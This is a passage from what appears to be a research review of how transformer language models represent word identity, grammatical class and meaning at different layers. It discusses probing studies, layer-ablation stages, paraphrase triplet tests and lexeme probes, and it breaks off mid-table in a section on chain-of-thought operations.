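Researchers still use learned mixtures. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) applies one to Llama 3 models to find where the models represent analogies.

Both numbers can be misleading. Neighbouring layers are so similar that the probe can shift weight between them with almost no effect on its performance, and a layer with longer vectors contributes more at the same weight. The expected layer is sensitive to small late gains. If a score rises by 15 points at layer 2 and by 1 point at layer 20, the expected layer is 3.1. If the gain at layer 20 is 2 points, it is 4.1. A few harder sentences in the test set can therefore move a task a whole layer later. A model also may not use the information that a probe can read from it, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports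 that probing for syntax does not explain how well models do on targeted tests of syntax.

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) provides the broadest recent support for the view that word properties become most accessible in a similar order across models. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of 9,966 English words at every layer of five encoders and five decoders. The properties came mostly from psychology experiments and included how pleasant or concrete people find each word. Word frequency was most accessible in earlier layers, and pleasantness and concreteness in later ones. When they averaged each word's hidden state over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 for some models of the same type.

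The order recurs across models, but it may rest on slight differences in score between layers. For words in context, the probes kept 80 to 90% of their best score through large parts of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff summarise each profile by its centre of mass, which weights each layer by how far its score exceeds that of the lowest-scoring layer. If a property scores 0.50 in the first five layers of a ten-layer model and 0.45 in the last five, its centre of mass is at 30% of depth. Swapping the two halves moves it to 80%, although their scores differ by only 0.05.

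Another weakness of their score is that it rewards layers where the probe badly overfits shuffled labels. The score is the variance the probe explains with the real labels minus the variance it explains with shuffled ones. The shuffled value was always negative, as low as −0.58, so subtracting it raised the score. This may be why the last fifth of encoder layers contained only 7% of the best layers by this score but 30% by the unadjusted one.

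### One item, two items, four items

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested the order in Llama-3.2-3B, a modern decoder with 28 layers. He gave the model very short texts and trained a classifier or regression at each layer to predict some property of the text.

| Property | Example | Layers where it was clearest | Relative depth |
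|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object has a feature, such as being edible | "An apple" | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Whether two items are related | "A church and organ" | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Whether a four-item analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 | 36–54% |

Some of these tests control for vocabulary well. In one, Bogdan paired plants and meats with herbivores and carnivores, and asked whether the animal would eat the food. He trained the classifier on one kind of animal and tested it on the other. The right answer for "leaf" therefore flipped between training and testing, so recognising the food did not help. Accuracy peaked at layer 10. In the harder analogy test, he made invalid versions by swapping the last two items, which kept the words and the related pairs the same.

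The samples are small, though. The test of general relatedness used 60 word pairs, and if the pairs are independent, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between single items and relations is wide enough to take seriously, but the gap between relations and analogies is not, and Bogdan calls it more subtle.

Three further results fit the fixed order poorly. In the first, Bogdan put about 100 words of identical filler after each text and recorded the model's activations at the last word of the filler. The classifiers still worked, but they worked best in deeper layers than before. So the deep layers were carrying a simple fact about the opening sentence, which is hard to describe as a higher level of abstraction.

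The much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 80 layers, had two peaks for relations and analogies, at layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33. The second peak, 31 to 41% of the way through the layers, is at about the same relative depth as the small model's only peak for relations. The small model has no peak matching the first, at 15 to 20%. Bogdan suggests that large models may run two hierarchies, one for phrases and one for longer contexts, but labels this speculation.

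Finally, syntax did not come before meaning. The classifiers distinguished past, present and future tense best at layers 3 to 5, within the range for single objects. The difference between simple and perfect tense became clearer up to layer 14 and then stayed clear. Bogdan considers the grammar tests inconclusive.

In these experiments, the number of items the model has to combine increases with depth. This may be because attention moves information between tokens once per layer, and judging an analogy requires relating two items, relating two others and then comparing the results. That sequence would produce Bogdan's order even in a model with no general progression from form to meaning.

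### Meaning in the middle, prediction at the end

According to the middle-peak account, training puts less pressure on a decoder than on BERT to keep the current word's meaning readable in the last layers. BERT is trained to restore the word at a hidden position, while a decoder is trained to use each position to predict the next word.

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested this on Llama 2 with Word-in-Context, a benchmark for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in a sentence about a river and one about savings. At each of 32 layers, they measured the cosine similarity between the word's two hidden states and used a cut-off, set on 638 other sentence pairs, to classify the meanings as the same or different.

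In "the bank of the river", a decoder's vector for "bank" can draw only on "the" and "bank". Liu and colleagues therefore also repeated each sentence and used the vector for the word's second occurrence, which can draw on the whole sentence. In a third version, they asked the model for the word's meaning in one word and used the vector for the colon at the end of the prompt. The table gives the best results on 1,400 test pairs, where guessing scores 50% and people reach 80%. The last column converts accuracy into d with the midpoint formula, so d describes the gap between the similarities of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs.

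| Model and token | Best layer | Accuracy | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the word in its sentence | 12 | 62.9% | 0.66 |
| Llama 2, the word in the repeated sentence | 7 | 68.4% | 0.96 |
| Llama 2, the final colon of the prompt | 20 | 69.2% | 1.00 |
| BERT-large, the word in its sentence | 22 | 71.0% | 1.11 |

At the word itself, accuracy in Llama 2 rose and then fell with depth, while BERT-large, which has 24 layers, did best near the top. Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's lower layers encode word meaning and its higher layers predict. But accuracy kept rising with depth at the colon and at the token just before the repeated word, so the higher layers also represent the word's meaning at positions where the model needs it to predict the next token. The fall in accuracy describes only the position of the word itself.

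Cheng and colleagues recorded representations at the last token of each text. In all five of their decoders, what probes could recover changed during the phase of high dimensionality. Sentence length and exact words became harder to recover, though the words became partly readable again later. Probes for scrambled word order, for a word that doesn't fit and for clauses in the wrong order reached or approached their best accuracy in this phase and mostly stayed there to the final layer, a pattern closer to a plateau than a peak. Syntactic and semantic tests levelled off in the same phase, which also counts against a fixed order of syntax first and meaning second. The probes were small neural networks, so they could read information that a linear probe or a difference of means would miss.

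The phase was much weaker when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, so it depends on more than vocabulary. They also found that models tended to predict the next token better when the phase began earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and prediction error). But the 15 data points came from only five models, and one of them, OPT, has by far the latest phase and could account for much of the correlation.

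Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the hidden states of every layer as text representations on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2 to 16% on average depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. The best of two dozen layers will usually beat any one layer chosen in advance, so the small end of that range is weak evidence, but a 16% advantage is too large to dismiss that way. Even the larger advantage may not reflect meaning, since a text's topic is often obvious from its vocabulary. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) points out that the 32 tasks are general benchmarks and don't test how models handle ambiguous words.

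Skean and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. For a single prompt, they measure how widely the token vectors spread over different directions:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the prompt's tokens, and $e^S$ is roughly the number of directions the tokens occupy. In Pythia-410M, this entropy dipped in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model discarding irrelevant detail. The dip is compatible with the high-dimensional phase, because Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts, and tokens within one text can be close together even when different texts are far apart.

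The dip may simply reflect the growth of one vector. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector can grow a thousandfold in the middle layers. In a prompt of 100 tokens whose vectors all point in different directions, making one vector a thousand times longer than the rest would cut $e^S$ from 100 to almost exactly 1, even if the other 99 vectors stayed the same.

### Four stages of inference

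Lad and colleagues approached the question by damaging models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without any retraining. The models still made 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Removing or displacing the first layer was catastrophic, and in some models so was swapping the last two, while the middle layers tolerated both interventions well. Together with measurements on three more model families, this led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages:

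| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and damage is severe |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
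| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates and obsolete features | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

Some of the evidence for the second stage again comes from Word-in-Context. Linear probes on the target word improved through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. Lad and colleagues also multiplied the intermediate hidden states by the unembedding matrix to see what the model would predict at each depth. These predictions were still very uncertain in the layers where the probes did best, and became more certain only in the second half of the model. Neurons that promote tokens were densest at about 85% of depth and became less common in the last tenth, where neurons that suppress tokens predominated.

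Lad and colleagues found some causal evidence for the final stage by repeating layers. When they ran a block of five layers from the later half of the model twice, its predictions became more certain than when it ran each layer once.

The stages describe averages, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are approximate, that they can overlap within one layer, and that individual tokens may go through them differently. The paper's 2025 version calls the last stage "residual calibration". The results of swapping adjacent layers fit broad stages much better than a strict layer-by-layer sequence, because a layer that depended on the previous layer's output should perform worse when it runs first.

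### Profiles that depend on the model and the task

BERT-large and Llama 2 gave such different curves on the same word pairs that one description of the layers can hardly fit both. Supporters of the model-dependent account usually attribute the difference to training. In Skean and colleagues' comparison, BERT's token entropy stayed high at all depths, Pythia's dipped in the middle, and Mamba, a decoder without attention, had a flatter curve than either. Image models showed a similar divide. In four models that don't learn by step-by-step prediction, the representations became more useful for classifying images through to the last layers, while those in AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, were most useful in the middle layers.

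Still, encoders and decoders don't divide neatly. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tracks a score, computed from cosine similarities, that falls as a model separates the different senses of a word:

| Model | Type | First layer listed | Lowest value listed | Last layer listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 0.66 | 0.21 (layer 11) | 0.21 (layer 11) |
| ELECTRA | Encoder | 0.69 | 0.25 (layer 6) | 0.54 (layer 11) |
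| GPT-2 | Decoder | 0.74 | 0.29 (layer 11) | 0.29 (layer 11) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Decoder | 0.91 | 0.26 (layer 10) | 0.48 (layer 20) |

GPT-2 and BERT separate word senses best in their last layers, while ELECTRA peaks in the middle and then reverses. ELECTRA is an encoder like BERT, but it is trained to detect words that another network has replaced, so its last layers may make more use of the exact word. Llama and Gemma have opposite curves for idioms, although both are decoders of similar size.

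Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the fixed order and the middle peak each hold for the type of model in which researchers found them. But their largest encoder has 570 million parameters and their smallest decoder has 14 billion, so any difference between the two types could equally come from size. They also found that how sharply a profile peaks depends more on the individual model than on its type.

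Skean and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison within one model. They examined two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had converted to attend in both directions. Token entropy was higher than in the original after unsupervised training, and lower after a further round of supervised training. Attention in both directions therefore doesn't guarantee high entropy, and later training can outweigh its effect.

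### Training different depths for words and facts

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, asked where a model can most easily learn something new. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. They added these matrices to all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or to only eight early, middle or late layers. Two of their five learning goals, attaching an invented word to a familiar concept and learning an invented fact, relate directly to words and meaning.

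They measured acquisition, which is accuracy on new and reworded prompts about the same item, and transfer, which is accuracy on prompts that use it in other ways:

| Goal and layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| New word, all layers | 99.7% | 84.9% |
| New word, early layers | 97.2% | 40.6% |
| New fact, all layers | 89.6% | 82.0% |
| New fact, early layers | 32.4% | 20.4% |
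| New fact, late layers | 52.1% | 63.1% |

Training only the early layers was nearly sufficient for learning a new word but worked poorly for learning a fact. This could count as evidence for the fixed order, but the results on transfer make that less clear. Models that had learned a word only in their early layers often failed to use it in new ways, and among the restricted versions, those trained in later layers did better. Models trained only in early layers were, however, better than models trained in all layers at not applying the new word where it didn't belong (68.0% to 39.7%).

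Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment in four other models. Counting the original, late layers did better than early ones at transferring facts in all five models, and early layers did better than late ones at acquiring words in four. If either direction were equally likely in each model, five out of five would happen 3% of the time and at least four out of five 19% of the time, so the result for words could easily be luck.

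Across all five goals, differences between goals explained 25.0% of the variation in the profiles, and differences between models explained 34.2%. With 75 profiles in five equal groups, chance alone would give each about 5%. Both clearly matter, and the larger share for the model is the strongest single figure for the model-dependent account. It probably overstates the model's effect somewhat, because Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the amount of training using Llama and reused it for the other models. Gemma learned one of the goals poorly until they gave it more examples.

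The experiment also shows where training is effective, which may not be where the model normally stores such information. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore describe their results as a map of interventions rather than of separate modules.

### Where the predictions differ

Arithmetic and translation prompts in their usual wording don't distinguish the accounts, because vocabulary already separates them at the first layer. Contrasts that hold the vocabulary constant are more informative:

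| Contrast in a decoder | Fixed order | Middle peak |
|---|---|---|
| Two senses of one word, at the word itself | d is highest near the top | d peaks by the middle, then falls |
| The same two senses, at a token where the answer depends on them | d is highest near the top | d stays high or keeps rising |
| Two tasks with the same range of answers | d rises and stays high | d falls in the last layers |
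| Two tasks with different answers | d rises and stays high | d stays high or rises again at the end |

In the first row, Llama 2 and the models that Lad and colleagues probed match the middle-peak account. The second row doesn't favor either account, because both allow a late rise.

The last two rows suggest a direct test. A researcher could write addition and subtraction problems with the same words and the same range of answers, then a second set in which every sum is above 50 and every difference is below 10. If the last layers mainly serve prediction, d should fall late in the first set, because preparing the answer adds variation within each category without moving the two averages apart. In the second set, d should hold steady or rise, because the answers differ between the categories. Under the fixed-order account, the two curves should look alike. The model-dependent account doesn't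 predict the shape of any single curve, but it implies that the same contrast will often give different shapes in different models, even when researchers match the prompts, the token and the measure.

Part of the dispute is only about what "semantic" means. Tenney and colleagues used it for relations within a sentence, such as who did what to whom. Liu and colleagues meant the sense of one word, and Tikhomirova and Wulff meant ratings such as pleasantness, which they contrast with "lexical" properties such as frequency. Bogdan's single objects are semantic too, but the model represents them best in the first quarter of its layers, where the classical order places surface form. Liu and colleagues' best layer for the repeated word is in the same range, at about 22% of depth. Neither result contradicts the finding that BERT resolves coreference late, because recognising that an apple is edible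 is a different task from working out whom "she" refers to.

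## Evidence that word identity persists at every depth

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured words and meaning in the same models and found that information about the exact words weakens after the first layers but stays substantial through the last. In some models, it partly recovers after the midpoint. The studies were testing whether this information is lost in deeper layers, as both the fixed-order and middle-peak accounts suggest, although the two accounts differ on where meaning is clearest.

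### Paraphrases and near-copies

If distances at a layer reflect meaning, a sentence should lie closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence that reuses its words to describe something else. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests this with triplets of an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor. For the anchor "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the paraphrase is "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes", and the distractor replaces "open" with "closed". The anchor shares eight of its nine words with the distractor but only six with the paraphrase.

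At each layer, they took either the average hidden state over all tokens or the last token's hidden state, scaled it to length 1, and measured the distances within each triplet. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor $a$ and the paraphrase $p$ are closer to each other than either is to the distractor $q$. Over $N$ triplets, the success rate is

$$\text{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,p,q)} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{dist}_\ell(a,p) < \min\{\operatorname{dist}_\ell(a,q),\ \operatorname{dist}_\ell(p,q)\}\big]$$

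where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If the distances had nothing to do with either wording or meaning, each of the three pairs would be the closest a third of the time, so chance is 33%.

Most of the hard triplets come from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 image captions whose distractors replace or swap an object, an attribute or a relation. In one swap, "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" becomes "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The two sentences contain the same words, so before the first layer their average vectors are identical and success is impossible. Any success at a later layer has to come from word order and context.

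The other dataset, CounterFact, is easier than it looks. For example, the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor shares three words with the paraphrase and two with the distractor, so a method that only counted shared words would correctly choose the paraphrase.

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, with and without instruction tuning, and two embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Failures occurred throughout the layers. They became less common in later layers, but many remained on SugarCrepe++ even near the top. Instruction tuning made little difference up to about the midpoint, after which the success rate rose faster in the tuned models. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact.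 On SugarCrepe++, they did well when the main object changed but struggled when only a colour, size or relation changed.

When a triplet fails, shared wording outweighs meaning in the overall distance. Changing "open" to "closed" alters one token, while the paraphrase alters half the sentence. A failure doesn't show that the meaning is missing, because a linear probe might still detect whether the boxes are open at that layer.

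*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that an ambiguous word's final-layer vectors look similar in two different contexts, yet swapping one for the other changes the model's predictions. In Qwen2.5-32B, one measure of the swap's effect rose from 0.24 in early layers to about 0.6 in the middle and 0.94 near the end. The nearly complete effect at the end is unsurprising if the model computes its prediction directly from the swapped vector. The small distance between the vectors is the more useful result, because it shows that two hidden states can look alike and still lead to different outputs.

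Shared wording also causes errors in tools that rely on deep layers. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, compares token vectors from layer 40 of a DeBERTa model. For each of 500 documents, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a text that reused the document's words but was about something else. In 64% of cases, BERTScore gave this text a score at least as high as the real summary's.

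### The dip at 40 to 60% of depth

Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to identify the token at each position from its hidden state. The probe applies a linear transformation to the hidden state and picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. It performed very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Its performance then partly recovered before falling again near the output.

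Triplet failures were most common in the same middle layers. When the researchers averaged over tokens, the success rate often dipped there before recovering. When they used the last token instead, it stagnated or rose slowly. Scores on standard tests of classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also fell at 40 to 60% of depth, so the signals for both words and meaning were weak in this region. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the final one.

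This conflicts with Skean and colleagues' claim that the compressed middle layers give the best representations. Rizwan and colleagues found the same compression with the same token entropy measure, but performance was poor where entropy was lowest and improved only after entropy began to rise. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Skean and colleagues used classification, clustering and reranking, and Rizwan and colleagues found no dip in performance on clustering or reranking.

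Part of the dip may also come from averaging over tokens. The very long first-token vector in many models' middle layers barely depends on the input. Call it $F$, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the remaining token vectors in two sentences. After scaling to length 1, the distance between the sentences is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert R_1 - R_2\rVert}{\lVert F\rVert}$$

if we ignore any part of $R_1$ and $R_2$ that lies along $F$. This compares sums instead of averages, so extra words add distance. The pizza paraphrase has two more words than its anchor, while the distractor has the same number, which would make the triplet fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. Gahtan and colleagues had to correct for the first token in Gemma-3-12B, which is one of the models tested here.

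The sentence results fit the averaging explanation fairly well. The last-token success rate mostly stagnated instead of dipping. On the standard tests, the embedding models' scores, which were also based on the last token, stayed level or rose slowly through the middle layers. But averaging can't explain the fall in token identity, because that probe reads one token at a time. Performance also dipped in the middle layers for a word-sense probe in Gemma-3-12B that reads single tokens. The evidence for a dip is therefore better for individual words than for whole sentences.

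### Lexemes, inflections and arbitrary labels

Li and Subramani had already published results in 2025 that show a similar dip in some models, although they describe the overall trend as a decline. Across 25 models and six languages, they trained linear probes to identify a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural).

They also trained each probe on a control task, in which every word form gets an arbitrary label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy therefore recovers the control accuracy, as in this table for English words in Gemma-2-2B:

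| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexeme accuracy | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Control accuracy for lexemes | 90.8% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Inflection accuracy | 93.6% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Control accuracy for inflection | 80.5% | 50.8% | 39.8% | 50.8% | 43.6% |

Lexeme accuracy dips at the midpoint and then partly recovers, as it also does in OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, it falls steadily across the five depths. The dip is therefore common in recent decoders but not general to transformers.

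Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero, although for English it reached 0.18. They conclude that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But selectivity can be low even when the word is easy to read, because control accuracy also measures word identity. The only way to predict an arbitrary label is to recognise the word form and remember its label. In Gemma-2-2B, control accuracy was still 60% at the last layer.

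Inflection behaves differently. At the input, the probe mostly seems to memorise which word forms are plural or past tense, since it does nearly as well with arbitrary labels. By the midpoint, inflection accuracy has risen slightly and accuracy on the arbitrary labels has halved, so selectivity (the difference between the two) has grown from 0.13 to 0.57. The probe must now be using something that different past-tense verbs share. Inflection has therefore become easier to generalise across words, even though 69% of lexemes can still be identified at the same layer.

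Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these constrain the form of the output, and lose word identity as the representation takes in more context. They also suggest that the lexeme task may be harder, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and rare words cause many of the remaining errors. That could explain much of the gap between lexeme and inflection accuracy. It explains the fall in lexeme accuracy with depth less directly, because the set of possible lexemes is the same at every layer. However, accuracy may fall more on a task with many rare answers as context adds variation to each word's vectors. In Turkish, which has many rare word forms, lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

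### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

Probe accuracies do not show how much of a hidden state each kind of information takes up. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this for words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged each word's hidden states within each class and split the average into four parts:

$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

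Here $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes. The item effect $\alpha_i$ is what the two uses of "walk" have in common, and the class effect $\beta_c$ is what verbs have in common. The interaction $\gamma_{ic}$ is the remainder, which is specific to "walk" as a verb.

An invented example with one coordinate and two words shows how the parts follow from the averages:

| | Noun | Verb | Word average |
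|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| cook | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Class average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The overall average is 5, so the item effects are 3 for "walk" and −3 for "cook", and the class effects are −1 for nouns and 1 for verbs. For "walk" as a verb, these add up to 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, but the actual value is 10, so the interaction is 1. Summing the squares over the four cells gives 36 for item, 4 for class and 4 for interaction, or 82%, 9% and 9% of the total. Each share is an eta squared computed on the averages.

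Sampling error would inflate these shares, and the interaction most of all, because it collects whatever the other parts leave over. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided each word's occurrences into two halves and estimated every part twice. If the two estimates of an interaction are $\gamma + e_1$ and $\gamma + e_2$, with independent errors that average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma+e_1)\cdot(\gamma+e_2)\big] = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2$$

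Squaring a single estimate would instead give $\lVert\gamma\rVert^2$ plus the average squared length of the error.

They applied this to six small decoders with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters: three from the Pythia family and three OPT models trained on a child-sized amount of text. The words were 78 forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each form appeared at least ten times in each class. At the final layer, the shares were:

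| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.657–0.846 | 0.828–0.904 |
| Class | 0.05–0.10 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Interaction | 0.096–0.245 | 0.045–0.094 |

At layer 0, before context has any influence, the interaction was nearly absent, with a share of 0.0009 to 0.0088. Both the class effect and the interaction then grew with depth. The three shares add up to 1, so the item share fell as the other two rose, but it was still about two thirds or more at the final layer. These shares describe only the averages. In individual occurrences, the item effect accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation at the final layer, the class effect for 1 to 3%, and the interaction for 2 to 8%. The rest depended on the particular context.

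A class effect this small can still produce a very large Cohen's d. In Pythia-1.4B, the noun–verb difference accounts for 2.4% of the variation and word identity for 18.8%. But the class difference lies along a single direction, while the item effects spread over as many as 77. Only 0.55% of the item effect lies along the class direction, which is 0.10% of the total variation. If word identity were the only source of spread along that direction, d would be

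$$\frac{2\sqrt{2.4}}{\sqrt{0.10}} \approx 10$$

Variation from context and the interaction must lower this figure, perhaps by a lot. Still, word identity hardly limits d here, even though it takes up about eight times as much of the hidden state as the class does.

The interaction matters for studies that use one direction for a whole category. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared noun–verb direction, then trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probes were 90% and 94% accurate, compared with about 50% with shuffled labels. The models therefore represent the noun–verb distinction partly in ways that differ from word to word, and a direction averaged over many words does not capture these differences.

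Some interaction may arise from the network's own nonlinearity. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which word and class contributed without interacting. On those languages, networks with a nonlinear layer formed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This interaction was much smaller than in the language models, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks. Carry-over from the preceding words explained only 8 to 21% of the language models' interaction at the final layer.

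### Sharing a word and sharing a meaning

Noun and verb uses of "walk" still have related meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* separates word from meaning more sharply by using words with unrelated senses, such as "bank". The study, from April 2026, compares four kinds of sentence pair, which share the word and the sense, only the word, only the sense (through a synonym), or neither. It covers 407 nouns and verbs, with synonyms available for 251 of them. For each kind of pair, the researchers measured the average cosine similarity between the activations of the feed-forward neurons at the target word. The score already used to compare encoders with decoders is a lexical ratio of these averages:

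$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same sense only}}{\text{same word and sense} - \text{neither}}$$

The ratio is easier to interpret with a little algebra. Let $W$ be the average gain in similarity from sharing the word, taken over pairs that do and do not share the sense, and let $S$ be the average gain from sharing the sense. The numerator then equals $W-S$ and the denominator $W+S$, so

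$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{W-S}{W+S}, \qquad \frac{W}{W+S} = \frac{1+R_{\text{lex}}}{2}$$

A ratio of zero means that word and sense contribute equally, and the word's contribution disappears only at −1. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last, so the word's share of the combined gain fell from 87% to just under 65%.

The ratio fell unevenly across layers. In GPT-2, it rose from 0.42 at layer 7 to 0.46 at layer 9 before dropping again. In LLaMA-2-13B, it rose between layers 10 and 20 but was back at 0.26 by layer 39. But the ratio stayed above zero at every layer of all nine models, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

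GPT-2's ratio is slightly higher at the first layer than the 0.71 computed from the token embeddings, and below 0.71 at every later layer. The paper argues from the first-layer increase that GPT-2 amplifies the effect of word form, but nearly all of the model's processing reduces the word's advantage. The size of the drop also depends on the words. In a repeat with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, GPT-2's ratio fell only from 0.98 to 0.57.

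The design favours word form in two ways. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so pairs meant to share a sense may also differ in meaning. The researchers also measured the neurons at the word's own position, where its identity is part of the input.

A separate analysis selected individual neurons that responded consistently to a particular word and computed Cohen's d between their responses to the word's two senses. In GPT-2, d was below 0.5 for 67% of these neurons and above 2 for only 0.1%. With ten sentences per sense, sampling error would leave about 72% below 0.5 if none of the neurons distinguished the senses. The result is therefore what one would expect if almost all of these neurons respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

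### What a rising d can mean

The same decomposition shows what happens when two task categories use different words. Suppose word $i$ makes up a share $p_i^A$ of the words in category A and $p_i^B$ in category B. If we average the hidden states over tokens and ignore interactions, the gap between the categories is

$$\bar h_A - \bar h_B = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \sum_i (p_i^A - p_i^B)\,\alpha_i$$

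The first term is the effect of the task and the second is the effect of vocabulary. The second term is zero in Houghton and colleagues' design because every word has the same weight in both classes. It is not zero for arithmetic and translation prompts, and because the item effects $\alpha_i$ persist to the last layer, vocabulary can contribute to d at every depth.

The recovery of word identity after the midpoint adds a complication. Suppose the vocabulary and task parts of the gap are at right angles and the spread within each category is always 1:

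| Relative depth | Vocabulary part | Task part | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

These numbers are invented, but the vocabulary column follows the pattern in the token-identity probe results. Between 50% and 75% of depth, d rises from 1.3 to 2.0. The task part doubles over this range, but vocabulary still accounts for 64% of the squared gap at 75%. If the task part had stayed at 0.6, d would still have risen to 1.7, so the rise in d alone doesn't show that a task representation emerges late.

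It is less certain how much this matters for the last token of a prompt. The studies of lexemes, grammatical classes and word senses all measured a word at its own position, where the residual stream carries its identity forward. Information about earlier words reaches the last token only through attention. It seems to persist there too, since Cheng and colleagues could partly recover the exact words from the last token in later layers. On CounterFact, the last token also did consistently worse in the triplet test than the average over tokens, which Rizwan and colleagues interpret as a sign of stronger lexical influence.

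Measuring the same word in every prompt removes part of the problem. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* describes a method that compares a word such as "current" in articles on physics, economics and geography. Before the first layer, every occurrence has the same vector apart from position, so any later separation must come from the context. But articles on physics also contain words like "electric" and "voltage", and attention can copy information about those words into the vector for "current". So a rising d would show that the vector has absorbed information from its context, but that information could still be only the vocabulary of the neighbouring words.

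## Controls that separate vocabulary from task

A large, consistent difference between two groups of hidden states may reflect a different property than the one the researcher intended to measure. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes correct answers to multiple-choice questions. They first compared hidden states for a question followed by its correct answer with hidden states for the question alone. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference was very consistent across questions, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27. But the option furthest along that direction was correct only 27.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The direction mostly corresponded to the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong. When they compared correct answers with wrong ones instead, the ratio fell to 10 and accuracy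 rose to 66.5%.

Wrong answers made a better comparison group because they had more in common with the correct ones. To separate task from vocabulary in the same way, a researcher needs prompts that use the same words for different tasks, or different words for the same task. Such prompts are hard to find in natural text, so most studies use several weaker controls.

### Eight operations in chains of thought

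Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, ran an unusually wide set of these controls. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B solved problems from two datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of questions that require a theorem. For each model and dataset, the researchers kept 500 to 700 correct responses. GPT-5 divided these into spans and labelled each span by its function. The main analysis covers eight operations:

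| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Restating that Ann has 3 pens |
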